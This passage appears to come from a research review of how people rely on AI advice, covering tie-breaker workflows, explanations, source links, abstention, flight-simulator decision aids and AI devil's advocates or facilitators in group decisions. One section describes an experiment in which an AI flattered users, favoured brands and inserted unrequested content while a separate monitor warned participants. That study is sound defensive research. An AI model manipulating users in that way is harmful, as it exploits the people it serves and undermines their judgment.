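| Second person broke the tie correctly | 71% | 47% |

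Out of 100 cases, people given advice would correctly settle about 17.5 of the 34 disagreements (0.34 × 21 + 0.80 × 13), while the tie-breakers would correctly settle about 21. That difference of 3.5 cases accounts for most of the reported gain.

The tie-breakers were hardly better than the people who saw advice at telling when the AI was right. The rates of accepting right advice and resisting wrong advice add up to 118% for the tie-breakers and 114% for the people who saw advice. The tie-breakers mainly sided with the AI more often, and in these disagreements it was usually right. Taking the AI's side every time would also have settled 21 of the 34 correctly. On average, the second person added accountability and a human view of the case, but no accuracy beyond the AI's own. But where people with advice already outperformed the AI, the workflow increased their lead.

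People tend to keep an answer they have already given. Passing a disagreement to a tie-breaker avoids this problem because the tie-breaker has no earlier answer to defend. In the deepfake and rearrest datasets, people recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's advice, so the workflow was partly being compared with the first step in the opening table, recording an answer first. That step helps people resist wrong advice, but it also makes them reject a lot of right advice.

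The workflow was about 10 percentage points more accurate than people who saw the advice when the AI was right, and 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. At those rates, the workflow is more accurate on average whenever the AI is right more than about 53% of the time, and in these datasets the AI was right 77% of the time. But the workflow would let through more of the AI's errors than ordinary review, so it is a poor choice for a team that mainly fears AI mistakes.

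People gained most when a high performer broke their ties, and did slightly worse than with AI advice when a low performer did. On the fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time, the workflow did worse than several versions of AI advice with explanations. A hospital could have junior doctors make the first judgment and send only the disagreements to a senior doctor, who would then see a minority of the cases.

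### What the second judgment costs

Between 22% and 49% of cases needed a tie-breaker, depending on the dataset, and a third did on average. If judging a case takes 5 minutes with or without advice, reviewing 100 cases with advice takes 500 minutes, and the workflow takes about 165 minutes more. At the average gain of 4.45 points, each extra correct decision takes about 37 additional minutes.

The time needed for each extra correct decision rises if advice makes people faster. If they spend 2 minutes on each case when they can see the AI's answer, review takes 200 minutes and the workflow takes 665, or about 104 minutes for each extra correct decision. That could be worthwhile to avoid missing a cancer but excessive for judging a beer review, the task in one of the ten datasets. The time any such step takes matters more under a deadline, as the alien-prescription experiment showed for people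 who answered before seeing advice.

All ten datasets used choices between two options, where a person and an AI that are both wrong always agree. Agreement is better evidence of a correct answer when a team asks for a figure. If the AI summary gives 2% and a colleague who hasn't read the summary also finds 2% in the report, they probably didn't make separate mistakes, although a misleading table heading could have caused the same error in both. Two whole summaries would never match, so the team has to turn the important parts of the document into questions with short answers and compare those answers.

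### When forcing people to think didn't help

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. One possible reason is that, as with the fake hotel reviews, people who can't judge a case well themselves gain little from being made to think harder about it.

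The main experiment in *AI Watchdog* examined manipulation rather than ordinary mistakes. In conversations with an AI, 150 participants planned a trip and prepared for a work presentation. The AI sometimes flattered them, favoured a brand or slipped in something they hadn't asked for. A separate tool monitored the conversation and either briefed participants about such tactics beforehand or warned them when one appeared. Each version was tested with and without a request for a response. A control group had no help.

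People in the control group followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A plain warning at the time of the recommendation reduced this to 53.7% (p = 0.004). When a written response was also required, people followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either the control group or the plain warning. Requiring a response therefore had no detectable benefit or harm. Neither version of the advance briefing significantly reduced compliance.

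Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message, so people may have resisted some recommendations without recognising the tactic, or noticed it and not bothered to report it. A well-timed warning is the sensible design for a team to try first because it takes only a second to read. A compulsory text box takes longer, so its benefits would have to justify the extra time.

These experiments were also too short to show what happens once the novelty wears off. Participants spent 15 minutes on average choosing ingredients and about an hour reviewing writing plans. At work, they would see the same prompt for months. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite security research in which people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them. Changing a warning's appearance slowed this decline.

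### Adding one step to a team document

Suppose the AI summary of the trial report contains 40 checkable claims. If all four members of the booking team spent 2 minutes answering a question about each claim, they would use 320 minutes in total, longer than it would take to read the report together. If two members answered questions about three claims, they would use 12 minutes.

The three claims should be ones that would change the decision if they were wrong and that someone can judge independently. The failure rate qualifies, and the cost of running the system might too. The third could be the conclusion that the system is ready, but this needs a different question because nobody can look it up. The number of training sessions held during the trial doesn't need a question unless the launch depends on it.

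The people who estimate the two figures should not have read the summary, which rules out the colleague who pasted it in. The member who answered the phones can estimate the failure rate from experience, and another member can estimate the cost. The question should be "What share of bookings failed during the whole trial?", because "Do you agree that 2% of bookings failed?" would reveal the AI's answer.

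The phone member writes 10%. The team has agreed to check the report whenever two figures differ by more than a factor of two, so a colleague looks up the table and finds 12%. The team doesn't need to vote because the number is printed in the report, though a vote makes sense for a diagnosis that no document can confirm. If the member had written 3%, the team would have accepted the 2% without checking. The step catches only errors large enough to surprise somebody, so a figure that could make the launch fail needs a direct check against the report, whatever anyone remembers.

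The colleague who pasted in the summary can answer the question about the conclusion: "What has to be true about the trial for this to hold?" She might write that the last week was typical of the whole period, which someone can then check. All three answers go into the document before the meeting, so others can read a doubt even if the person who had it would rather not raise it aloud.

After a few months, the team would need to check whether people still think about the questions. First estimates that match the AI's figure exactly would suggest that people are reading the summary before answering. Another warning sign would be the same sentence about assumptions pasted into every document. Faster answers and fewer queried claims would be weaker evidence, because people also get quicker with practice and the AI might have improved.

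Suppose people query 6 of 60 AI claims in the first month and 1 of 60 in the fourth. To find out why, the team can check a random sample of each month's unqueried claims against their sources. If the fourth month's sample contains fewer errors than the first's, the summaries have probably improved. If it contains as many or more, people have stopped checking. Ten claims a month would be too few to show a difference, so the team would have to pool several months of samples or share the work with other teams.

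If people have stopped looking, adding more questions would probably make the problem worse. The team could occasionally reword the questions, give them to different members, and drop any that have never led anyone to open the report.

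## Explanations, uncertainty signals and support for people's own reasoning

A question about the failure rate may get a member of the booking team to open the trial report, but she still has to find the right table in forty pages. If the AI system added to its 2% figure, "Failures were rare because staff received training before the trial," the explanation would give her nothing to check against the report and would make the wrong figure easier to believe. A link to the table would take her to where she can see the mistake, without arguing for the figure. Any addition to an AI's answer can make an error easier to find, make the answer more persuasive, or do both.

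### When an explanation exposes the mistake

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people recruited online had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could see the error.

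The first study used mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but made no notable difference in the other two. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of solving the maze themselves. Tracing the path saves hardly any work in a small maze but a lot in a large one. The researchers had expected a reduction in the medium mazes too, so the saving may have to be quite large before people bother to check.

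Later studies varied how hard the explanation was to check. Written directions ("left, up, right, up") took more effort to check than a highlighted path, because people had to map the words onto the maze. Another version coloured the part of the path beyond the wall blue. Explanations reduced overreliance more when they took less effort to check. Overreliance also fell when correct answers earned more money, which fits the cost-benefit account of checking.

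These explanations always revealed the AI's mistakes, and participants had practised with feedback on their answers. An LLM that misreads a table can give a fluent explanation with no visible sign of the error.

### Reasons that persuade

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested explanations written by GPT-4. Their 95 participants, about half trained tutors and the rest recruited online, judged whether tutors had praised students effectively, for example by praising effort instead of just saying "good job". GPT-4's verdict was right for 16 of every 20 comments. Each participant used five displays in turn, two of which highlighted the words GPT-4 had identified as good praise.

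| | Wrong when the AI was wrong | Wrong when the AI was right | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 53% | 24% | 71% |
| Verdict alone | 71% | 17% | 72% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 72% | 15% | 73% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 77% | 14% | 74% |
| Verdict, highlighting and written reasons | 78% | 12% | 75% |

The table combines the averages for tutors and non-tutors. Even without AI, people got 53% of the first group of cases wrong, so only part of the 71% to 78% is due to GPT-4's influence.

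Written reasons significantly increased overreliance and reduced underreliance (p = 0.004 for each). Highlighting had no significant effect on either. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. People spent 11 or 12 seconds on each comment with an explanation, compared with about 6 seconds when they saw only the verdict.

On average, adding written reasons increased people's mistakes by about 6 percentage points when the AI was wrong and reduced them by about 3 points when it was right. At those rates, reasons would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was right more than about two thirds of the time, and even then people would accept more of its errors.

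Highlighting may have helped in the large mazes because it saved people a search. But people judged the tutors' comments in about 7 seconds without AI, so they had little to search for. The hard part was deciding whether the highlighted words were good praise, and the highlighting didn't make that easier.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, used GPT-4 to explain another model's recommendations. One group of 134 people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and another of 150 judged whether a defendant would reoffend. The recommendations came from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and were right 76% of the time on income and 62% on reoffending. GPT-4 wrote a short analysis of how each fact in a person's profile might have led to the recommendation. Participants saw all the analyses at once, some of them one at a time, or none.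 Accuracy, overreliance and underreliance did not differ significantly between these three conditions in either task.

The researchers asked GPT-4 to explain how each fact could support the recommendation, so the analyses supported wrong recommendations as well as right ones. They gave readers the best case for the advice but didn't help them judge whether to believe it.

In a second experiment, software chose which analyses to show participants. It estimated the right answer by combining the model's recommendation with a prediction of what a person would decide alone, then selected the analyses most likely to move the participant towards that answer. Accuracy rose and overreliance fell, but the software had done much of the evaluating. If its estimate were wrong, it would show people the analyses most likely to persuade them of the wrong answer.

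### Sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared explanations with sources. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. The participants looked for sources to verify the answers and treated contradictions as a sign that an answer might be unreliable.

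The researchers then gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers attributed to a fictional LLM called Theta. They had prepared the answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service. Some answers were right and others wrong, and each could come with a supporting explanation, clickable sources, both or neither.

Explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations. Both made people more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

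People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or missing. Like the path through the wall, a contradiction lets readers see that something is wrong without knowing the right answer. The evidence is limited because only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. The contradictions also arose naturally, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

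Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting such contradictions. If the booking summary included both a 2% failure rate and a later statement that one caller in eight couldn't complete a booking, the system could show the two sentences side by side without having to determine which was right.

A source link may make an answer look well supported even if nobody opens it. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study of AI search in which people rarely clicked on links, and other studies in which LLM answers contained inaccurate or invented sources. A link to the cover of a forty-page report also looks like evidence, but the reader still has to find the relevant passage.

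### Admitting doubt or declining to answer

An AI system can also indicate which parts of its answer are uncertain. In studies summarised by Kim and colleagues, researchers highlighted uncertain passages or added expressions of doubt to the text. Only some of these signals helped people rely on the answers appropriately.

Uncertainty signals can save a lot of checking if they identify the right claims. Suppose a summary contains 40 claims, four of them wrong, and each takes 5 minutes to check. Checking claims at random takes an average of 50 minutes per error found. If the system marks eight claims as uncertain and three of them are wrong, checking those eight takes about 13 minutes per error. But if the marks are unrelated to the errors, checking the marked claims is no faster than checking at random, and readers may wrongly assume that the other 32 are correct. A team could test whether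 the marks are related to errors by checking a sample of marked and unmarked claims.

People can also ignore these signals. In the quiz study described earlier, teams rarely based a revision on an AI's confidence score.

An AI can express doubt more forcefully by giving no answer. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and a team accepts eight of the wrong ones. If the AI declined to answer 15 of the questions, including six it would have got wrong, the team could accept at most four wrong answers, even if it accepted everything the AI said. But the team would also lose nine right answers and have to work out all 15 itself.

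Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to an AI's advice after it has declined to answer. Their 455 participants each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card, with advice written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every decision had two good options, and the rest were clearly worse. The researchers told some participants that the system would advise only when its input was likely to help, and these participants saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The other participants received advice every time. For the last two decisions, the system followed the same rules for giving advice in both groups.

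Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills most highly, those who had gaps in the advice switched to the recommended option 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those who always got advice. Among everyone else, the rate was 68.1% with gaps and 73.4% without, a difference that was not significant in the main analysis. The effect of the gaps differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.016).

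Gaps in the advice seem to have prevented a decline in the experts' willingness to take it. When their first answer was wrong, experts who always got advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. Among those who had gaps, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. These figures come from only 182 answers, and the decline was only marginally significant.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to lower mental effort, because with the gaps, confident people don't have to repeatedly weigh advice against their own judgment. The experts did report less effort, but this accounted for only an estimated 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference.

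Another possible explanation is that the comparison group got a recommendation to choose the alternative good option where the other group got no advice. Experts who had already chosen well might have found this pointless and paid less attention afterwards. The researchers found no sign that experts who met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but they checked this only among experts who always got advice.

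The advice in the experiment was always sound and the system withheld it at random, so the results don't show whether declining to answer helps people catch errors. If the later advice had been wrong, the same increase in acceptance would have meant more overreliance.

### Helping before there is an answer

A system can also help people gather facts or find gaps in a plan before it recommends anything. Zhang and Reicherts (2025) call this process-oriented support in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*. They argue that people who work forward from the facts stay more involved in a decision than people who start with a recommendation and work backward to judge it.

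Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested this idea with 32 professional pilots, each working alone in a flight simulator. In the most informative scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing, and the pilot had to choose another airport. Hanover looked like a good choice, but many other flights to Hamburg would also divert there. The system had no information about traffic, so pilots had to think of this themselves.

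Eight pilots used each of four versions. The "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, with no machine learning.

| Version | Before the emergency | After the emergency | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover and mentioned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No display | Table of airports with weather, runway and fuel data | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | No display | Ranked table with coloured warnings and up to three recommended airports | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
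| Continuous hints | Table with coloured warnings | Warnings adjusted to the emergency, with no recommendation | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | Table with coloured warnings | Ranked table with coloured warnings and up to three recommended airports | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Only the version with recommendations alone differed significantly from no AI (one-sided p = 0.02). Pilots using it were six times as likely as pilots without AI to choose Hanover without considering traffic, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.92 to 39. The differences between the AI versions are even less certain, with the same test giving a one-sided p of about 0.16 for the gap between 6 of 8 and 3 of 8. Zhang and Reicherts write that continuous hints led to less overreliance than recommendations, but groups of eight are too small to establish that.

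Some pilots also avoided Hanover without thinking about traffic. Two of the seven who did so without AI didn't mention traffic as a reason. If we count only pilots who avoided Hanover and mentioned traffic, the version that combined hints and recommendations did as well as no AI. That makes it the most promising AI version to test with more pilots.

Hints can bias people too. Several airports, including Berlin, had slightly wet runways, which the AI versions marked in red. Pilots without AI treated the wet runways as a minor issue, but many who saw the red marks found them hard to ignore, even though they considered the runways safe. A coloured warning beside every small problem in the booking report could draw the team's attention away from the failure rate.

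In another scenario, a passenger had a heart attack. Pilots who had seen hints during normal flight and then got recommendations decided 82 seconds faster than those who got only recommendations, a borderline difference (p = 0.073). Many of the pilots who got both had already planned where to go in an emergency, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots without such a plan had to check the recommendation before deciding.

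### Feedback on a person's own plan

An LLM can follow people's reasoning more closely if they write it down. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, tested this with 21 people, 18 of whom had invested in exchange-traded funds. Participants revised an imaginary portfolio twice, each time with a different GPT-4o tool. One tool recommended funds to buy or sell when they pressed a button. With the other, they wrote what they planned to trade and why, and the tool returned their text with feedback inserted in bold. The researchers had instructed this second tool to point out risks and gaps, and to avoid recommending specific funds.

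| | Feedback on own plan | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Funds examined, out of 31 | 19.7 | 12.9 |
| Felt confident in their decision | 67% | 86% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 67% | 43% |
| Found the tool helpful | 81% | 71% |
| Said it gave them new insights | 52% | 67% |

People examined more funds when they wrote a plan than when they received recommendations, but they were less often confident in their decision. About 23% of final trades made with the planning tool were not in the person's original plan, while 45% of trades made with the recommendation tool came directly from its recommendations. These percentages don't show which tool influenced people more, because people might have made the recommended trades anyway.

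According to the abstract, feedback led to slightly better outcomes, but the results are mixed. Feedback increased the number of countries in the portfolio somewhat more, while recommendations improved the balance across industries slightly more. Both differences were small compared with the variation between people, and the researchers ran no significance tests. They also planted no errors, so the experiment can't show whether either tool helps people catch wrong advice. Participants were evenly split on which tool they preferred overall.

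Zhang and Reicherts note that feedback can come too late, when people have settled on a plan. They suggest offering it when someone has a rough idea but is still weighing the pros and cons. For example, a member of the booking team might write, "We can launch because few bookings failed in the last week." The system could ask whether the earlier weeks were similar, which would direct her to the evidence without giving her a conclusion. If it instead replied that only 2% of bookings had failed in the whole trial, it would add the original error to her reasoning.

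### What to put on a shared display

The experiments in this section all tested people individually, so the following suggestions for a group are inferences. It is probably most useful to show the 2% beside the part of the table it came from, including the heading. If the summary gives 2% as the share of bookings that failed during the trial, but the table's heading is "Final week", a colleague can see within seconds that the periods don't match. An excerpt that showed only "2%" would seem to confirm the claim.

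Quick checks are especially useful when a whole group is waiting. If all four members watch a 20-second check, it uses 80 seconds of their combined time. If an error would lead to 60 minutes of rewriting, the check is worthwhile when the chance of error is above about 2%. The five-minute search described earlier, with everyone waiting, was worthwhile only when that chance was above 33%.

The display should also state what material the system used. In interviews, 17 of the 32 pilots asked what the system took into account, while only a few asked how it worked. The booking summary could say, "Based on the trial report only; phone complaints not included." The member who answered the phones would then know that she had information the summary lacked. If the report gives no figure for training costs, a visible blank would be better than a plausible estimate, because a colleague may know the figure.

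The AI's written reasons could stay hidden until someone asks for them, since they take time to read and may make a wrong claim more convincing. Claims should be marked as uncertain only if the team has found that marked claims are wrong more often than unmarked ones. A link to the source can always be visible, but one named person should be responsible for opening it.

To test the display, the team could give colleagues who haven't read the report several summaries, some correct and some with one wrong figure. Only half the colleagues would see the added material. The material is helping people check if they find more of the wrong figures without rejecting more of the right ones. If they work faster but accept more of the wrong figures, it is persuading them.

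## Using AI or peers to bring disagreement into group decisions

Putting the 2% beside the right table helps only if someone notices that the two don't match and says so. The booking team could also arrange for a colleague or an AI system to raise objections. One way is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. Researchers have tested four designs, which differ in what they challenge and who speaks.

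| Design | What it challenges | Who speaks | What prompts a message | What the message contains | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | The AI's advice, when the two disagree | Another person or a second AI | Every case, or a request | A separate verdict | The person deciding |
| Devil's advocate against the AI | The AI's advice | An AI | The AI's recommendation | An objection to the recommendation | The whole group |
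| Devil's advocate against the majority | The view most members hold | An AI, sometimes passing on a member's view | A set number of messages, or quick agreement | A question, or a case for another option | The whole group |
| Facilitator | No particular view | An AI or a person | A timer, or signs that the discussion needs help | Requests for facts, prompts to quiet members, summaries | The whole group, or one member |

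As long as the whole booking team accepts the AI's 2% figure, a devil's advocate would question it whether the role is to argue against the AI or against the majority. But if the member who answered the phones persuades two colleagues that the figure is too low, an advocate against the AI would support them, while an advocate against the majority would defend the wrong figure.

Chiang and colleagues compared these two targets in a 2024 experiment, *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. They found some evidence that groups relied on an AI's recommendations more appropriately when the advocate argued against the recommendations.

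### A second opinion on the AI's advice

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested how second opinions affect people working alone. In three experiments with 428, 516 and 336 online workers, participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model gave a prediction for every review.

In the first experiment, some participants also saw the verdict of a peer, a randomly chosen online worker. They accepted wrong AI advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, and both effects were stronger when the peer disagreed with the AI more often. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly, but they took longer to decide and felt more confident when they were right. The second experiment presented the extra verdict as coming from either a peer or another AI model, and the results were similar for both.

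A numerical example shows why underreliance rises. Suppose the AI judges 80 of 100 reviews correctly, the peer judges 70 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 38 reviews, with the AI right on 24 and the peer right on 14. Someone who sides with the peer in every disagreement corrects 14 of the AI's errors but introduces 24 new ones. Lu and colleagues similarly concluded from an exploratory analysis that second opinions had limited benefit because they often contradicted the AI when it was right.

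Disagreement is more useful for deciding which reviews to check. If each check takes 5 minutes and always finds the right answer, checking all 100 reviews takes 25 minutes per error found. Checking only the 38 reviews on which the AI and the peer disagree takes about 14 minutes per error, but it misses the six that both get wrong.

The third experiment let some participants request a peer's opinion. Across everyone who had this option, including people who never used it, the results resembled those of the first two experiments, except that decisions took no longer. People who asked at least once accepted less wrong advice than comparable people without the option, and they didn't reject more right advice. This held only when the peer usually agreed with the AI. Because participants chose whether to ask, those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

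Opinions on request would save the booking team time, but someone has to doubt the 2% before she asks for one.

### Supporting a junior member against the majority

A group member with little power may keep her doubts to herself. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* tested two ways for an AI to help her. Its 96 participants, all Korean, formed 24 groups of three seniors and one junior, with roles assigned at random. The seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus. The researchers told seniors to protect the company's stability and juniors to prove themselves with bold choices, so the junior usually started out as the only dissenter.

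Each group held two 20-minute text discussions, about whom to promote and which contractor to hire. One discussion had no AI. In the other, a system running on GPT-4o posted a counterargument to the majority's view after about every eight messages, usually as a gentle question. Everyone could see that these counterarguments came from an AI.

In 12 of the groups, the junior could also send the system a private message, which it reworded and posted as its own. Only the junior knew about this feature. The system also kept posting its own counterarguments so that the seniors couldn't tell which messages came from the junior.

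| Juniors' averages | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety, out of 7 | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised, out of 7 | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process, out of 7 | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

When the AI only gave counterarguments, juniors felt significantly less marginalised than without AI and were more satisfied with the process and the decision. The AI's objections could also move a junior towards the majority. One participant said they "made me see the seniors' point of view again".

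When the AI relayed their messages, juniors instead felt more marginalised and less able to influence the group. They also typed more, though this increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some seniors ignored the AI's messages because they came from an AI. They didn't realise, as the junior did, that some of the words were hers.

The private channel also gave juniors more to do. They had to follow the discussion, decide what to say openly and what to send to the AI, and wait for the AI's next turn. One complained of having "so many things to think about". Juniors with this channel reported significantly more mental demand and time pressure than juniors without AI, although ratings of effort and frustration did not differ significantly. Juniors with the channel also worried about authorship. One found the AI's wording too formal, and another asked who would be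 responsible if the AI's argument changed the decision.

About 80% of the groups' decisions still matched the seniors' preference. Neither the safe option nor the bold one was correct, so this doesn't mean the groups decided badly. The experiment shows that counterarguments can improve how a junior experiences a discussion, but not whether they improve decisions.

### Four papers about one experiment

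Three related papers could make this evidence look stronger than it is. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports on 48 people in 12 groups that received only AI counterarguments. These are almost certainly 12 of the 24 groups in the larger report. In both papers, the juniors' psychological safety with the AI averaged 4.08, with a standard deviation of 2.15. The average rating of the decision, 4.96, also matches the average of the two ratings in the larger report.

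In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee and Lee (2026) summarise the 96-person experiment and argue that hiding who holds a view can also deprive that person of credit for it. In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe the system without testing it. The four papers therefore provide evidence from one experiment, with 12 juniors in each AI condition.

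The overlap helps to interpret the table. In the smaller report, juniors rated their psychological safety at 3.67 without AI and 4.08 with counterarguments, a small and nonsignificant rise. The average without AI across all 24 juniors was 4.25, so the 12 in the groups with the private channel must have averaged about 4.83 without AI, compared with 3.17 with it. The table understates this difference and wrongly suggests that counterarguments alone made juniors feel slightly less safe.

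### Drawing out facts that only one member knows

Group members can also fail to disagree because none of them has heard all the facts that would give them reason to. The member who answered the phones knows about the complaints, and another may know that the trial's last week was unusually quiet. The two facts together might stop the launch, though neither would alone.

Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks, in which a group can identify the best option only if members share facts that each of them alone knows. Groups tend to repeat what everyone already knows, so they often choose the wrong option.

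*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) used such a task with 1,475 participants in 281 groups. Five members had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Eldoron was the best choice, scoring 6 to Myloria's 2 and Cragnio's 0 when each positive fact added a point and each negative fact subtracted one. But each member saw only a selection of the facts, which favored Myloria.

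Some groups had no help, and others were asked in a single message to share what they knew. The rest had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or GPT-4o. The facilitators had no information about the cities. Their job was to get everyone to contribute and to keep track of the pros and cons. GPT-4o posted to the whole group every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

| | No help | One message | Human facilitator | GPT-4o facilitator |
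|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional facts shared, compared with no help | – | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Groups in which every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups whose shared facts favoured the best city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups that chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

GPT-4o significantly increased the number of facts shared, out of a possible 30, but the groups' choices did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.42).

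The third row helps explain why. In 60% of the groups without help, the facts members had shared already favoured Eldoron, yet only 31% chose it. These groups mainly needed to make better use of the facts they had. Information about Myloria was also more strongly associated with the groups' choices than information about Eldoron, which suggests that members held on to their first preference. The scoring assumes that all facts matter equally, but a group could reasonably care more about transport than humidity.

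Facilitation also took up some of the group's attention. GPT-4o sent seven messages of 79 words on average, or about 550 words in total, which would take more than two of the ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The human facilitators sent nine messages of nine words on average. Participants rated GPT-4o as better at drawing out and summarising information, but also as more distracting. Some disliked being asked by name to contribute, while others said it reminded them to share. Workload ratings did not differ between conditions.

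### A facilitator that chooses when to speak

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, found a large improvement in decisions. In their study, 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship, meaning the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. The table shows how many exceptional ratings each source of information contained.

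| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Known only to member 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Known only to member 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Known only to member 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Candidate A was the best, but based on their own information, member 1 would choose A, member 2 would choose B, and member 3 would choose C.

In two of the three conditions, GPT-5 followed the discussion and, after a new message, scored from 0 to 100 how helpful each of three interventions would be: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or a devil's-advocate message arguing for a rival candidate. The system sent the highest-scoring one if its score was above 70. Quick agreement without objections raised the devil's-advocate score, and a recent intervention of the same kind lowered it. Some groups had a shared facilitator whose messages everyone saw, while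 in others each member had a private one.

Without a facilitator, 32.6% of groups voted unanimously for candidate A. With either a shared facilitator or private ones, 56.5% did (p = 0.022 for each). Groups with the shared facilitator also mentioned more of the six privately held facts about A, averaging 2.3 compared with 1.7 for groups without a facilitator. Groups with private facilitators averaged 1.9, which was not significantly more than without one, so more sharing can't fully explain the better results.

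Some of the improvement may have come from greater agreement. Groups succeeded only if all three members voted for A, and a bonus depended on success. The odds of a unanimous vote, regardless of the candidate chosen, were 4.1 times as high with private facilitators and 4.8 times as high with a shared one as in groups without facilitators.

If 45% of the groups without a facilitator voted unanimously, these odds ratios imply that about 77% did so with private facilitators and 80% with a shared one. About 72% of the unanimous votes would have been right in all three conditions. Facilitation would then have helped groups agree without making their agreement more reliable, and the share of groups that unanimously chose a wrong candidate would have risen from about 12% to between 21% and 23%. If 60% of the groups without a facilitator voted unanimously, facilitation would have raised the proportion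 of unanimous votes that were right from 54% to about 65%, so it would also have improved the groups' judgment.

An exploratory analysis also suggests that sharing facts doesn't fully explain why groups succeeded. Córdova and colleagues counted how many members of each group could tell that A was best from their own information and the discussion. In nearly half of the successful groups with a facilitator (25 of 52), at most one member could. That member may have persuaded the others, or the others may have gone along to secure the bonus.

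The distinction matters to the booking team because after a two-to-two vote on whether to launch, they would probably look at the report again, whereas a unanimous vote based on the 2% would lead to a launch.

### Why one facilitator improved decisions and the other didn't

Alsobay and colleagues treated the city that most members reported as the group's decision. In about 90% of groups, every member reported the same city, so facilitation had little room to improve the groups' results by increasing agreement.

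Their task may also have been harder, because every member began with a reason to prefer the same wrong city. In the hiring task, one member began with a reason to prefer the right candidate, and the other two had reasons to prefer different wrong ones. A facilitator could help a group that starts out divided by prolonging the disagreement.

The two facilitators also differed in that GPT-4o sent messages on a schedule, while the newer GPT-5 sent them when it judged they would help, and could argue for an alternative. GPT-5's shared version also had information that a workplace assistant would usually lack. Its instructions listed which member had private information on which topics, so it could ask the right person about teaching or funding, though it wasn't given the candidates' ratings. In the booking team's meeting, someone would have to tell the assistant that one member had answered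 the phones.

Comparing the two experiments can't separate the effects of these differences. The hiring experiment also doesn't show how much the devil's advocate contributed, because the groups received summaries and nudges too. About 98% of participants with private facilitators received a summary, but only 56% received a devil's-advocate message. With the shared facilitator, the figures were 100% and 76%.

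Participants preferred the shared facilitator, rating it significantly higher on seven of eight questions. Some of those with private facilitators disliked that each member received different messages. Private messages can spare a quiet person the embarrassment of a public prompt, but colleagues can't correct a misleading message they can't see.

### Real and assigned dissent

Research on human dissent suggests that an AI advocate may help less than a colleague with a real objection. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that sincere dissent stimulated more thought than dissent from someone assigned to disagree. A colleague who believes a failure rate is too high can explain what she saw and answer questions about it, while an assigned advocate may stop after raising the objection.

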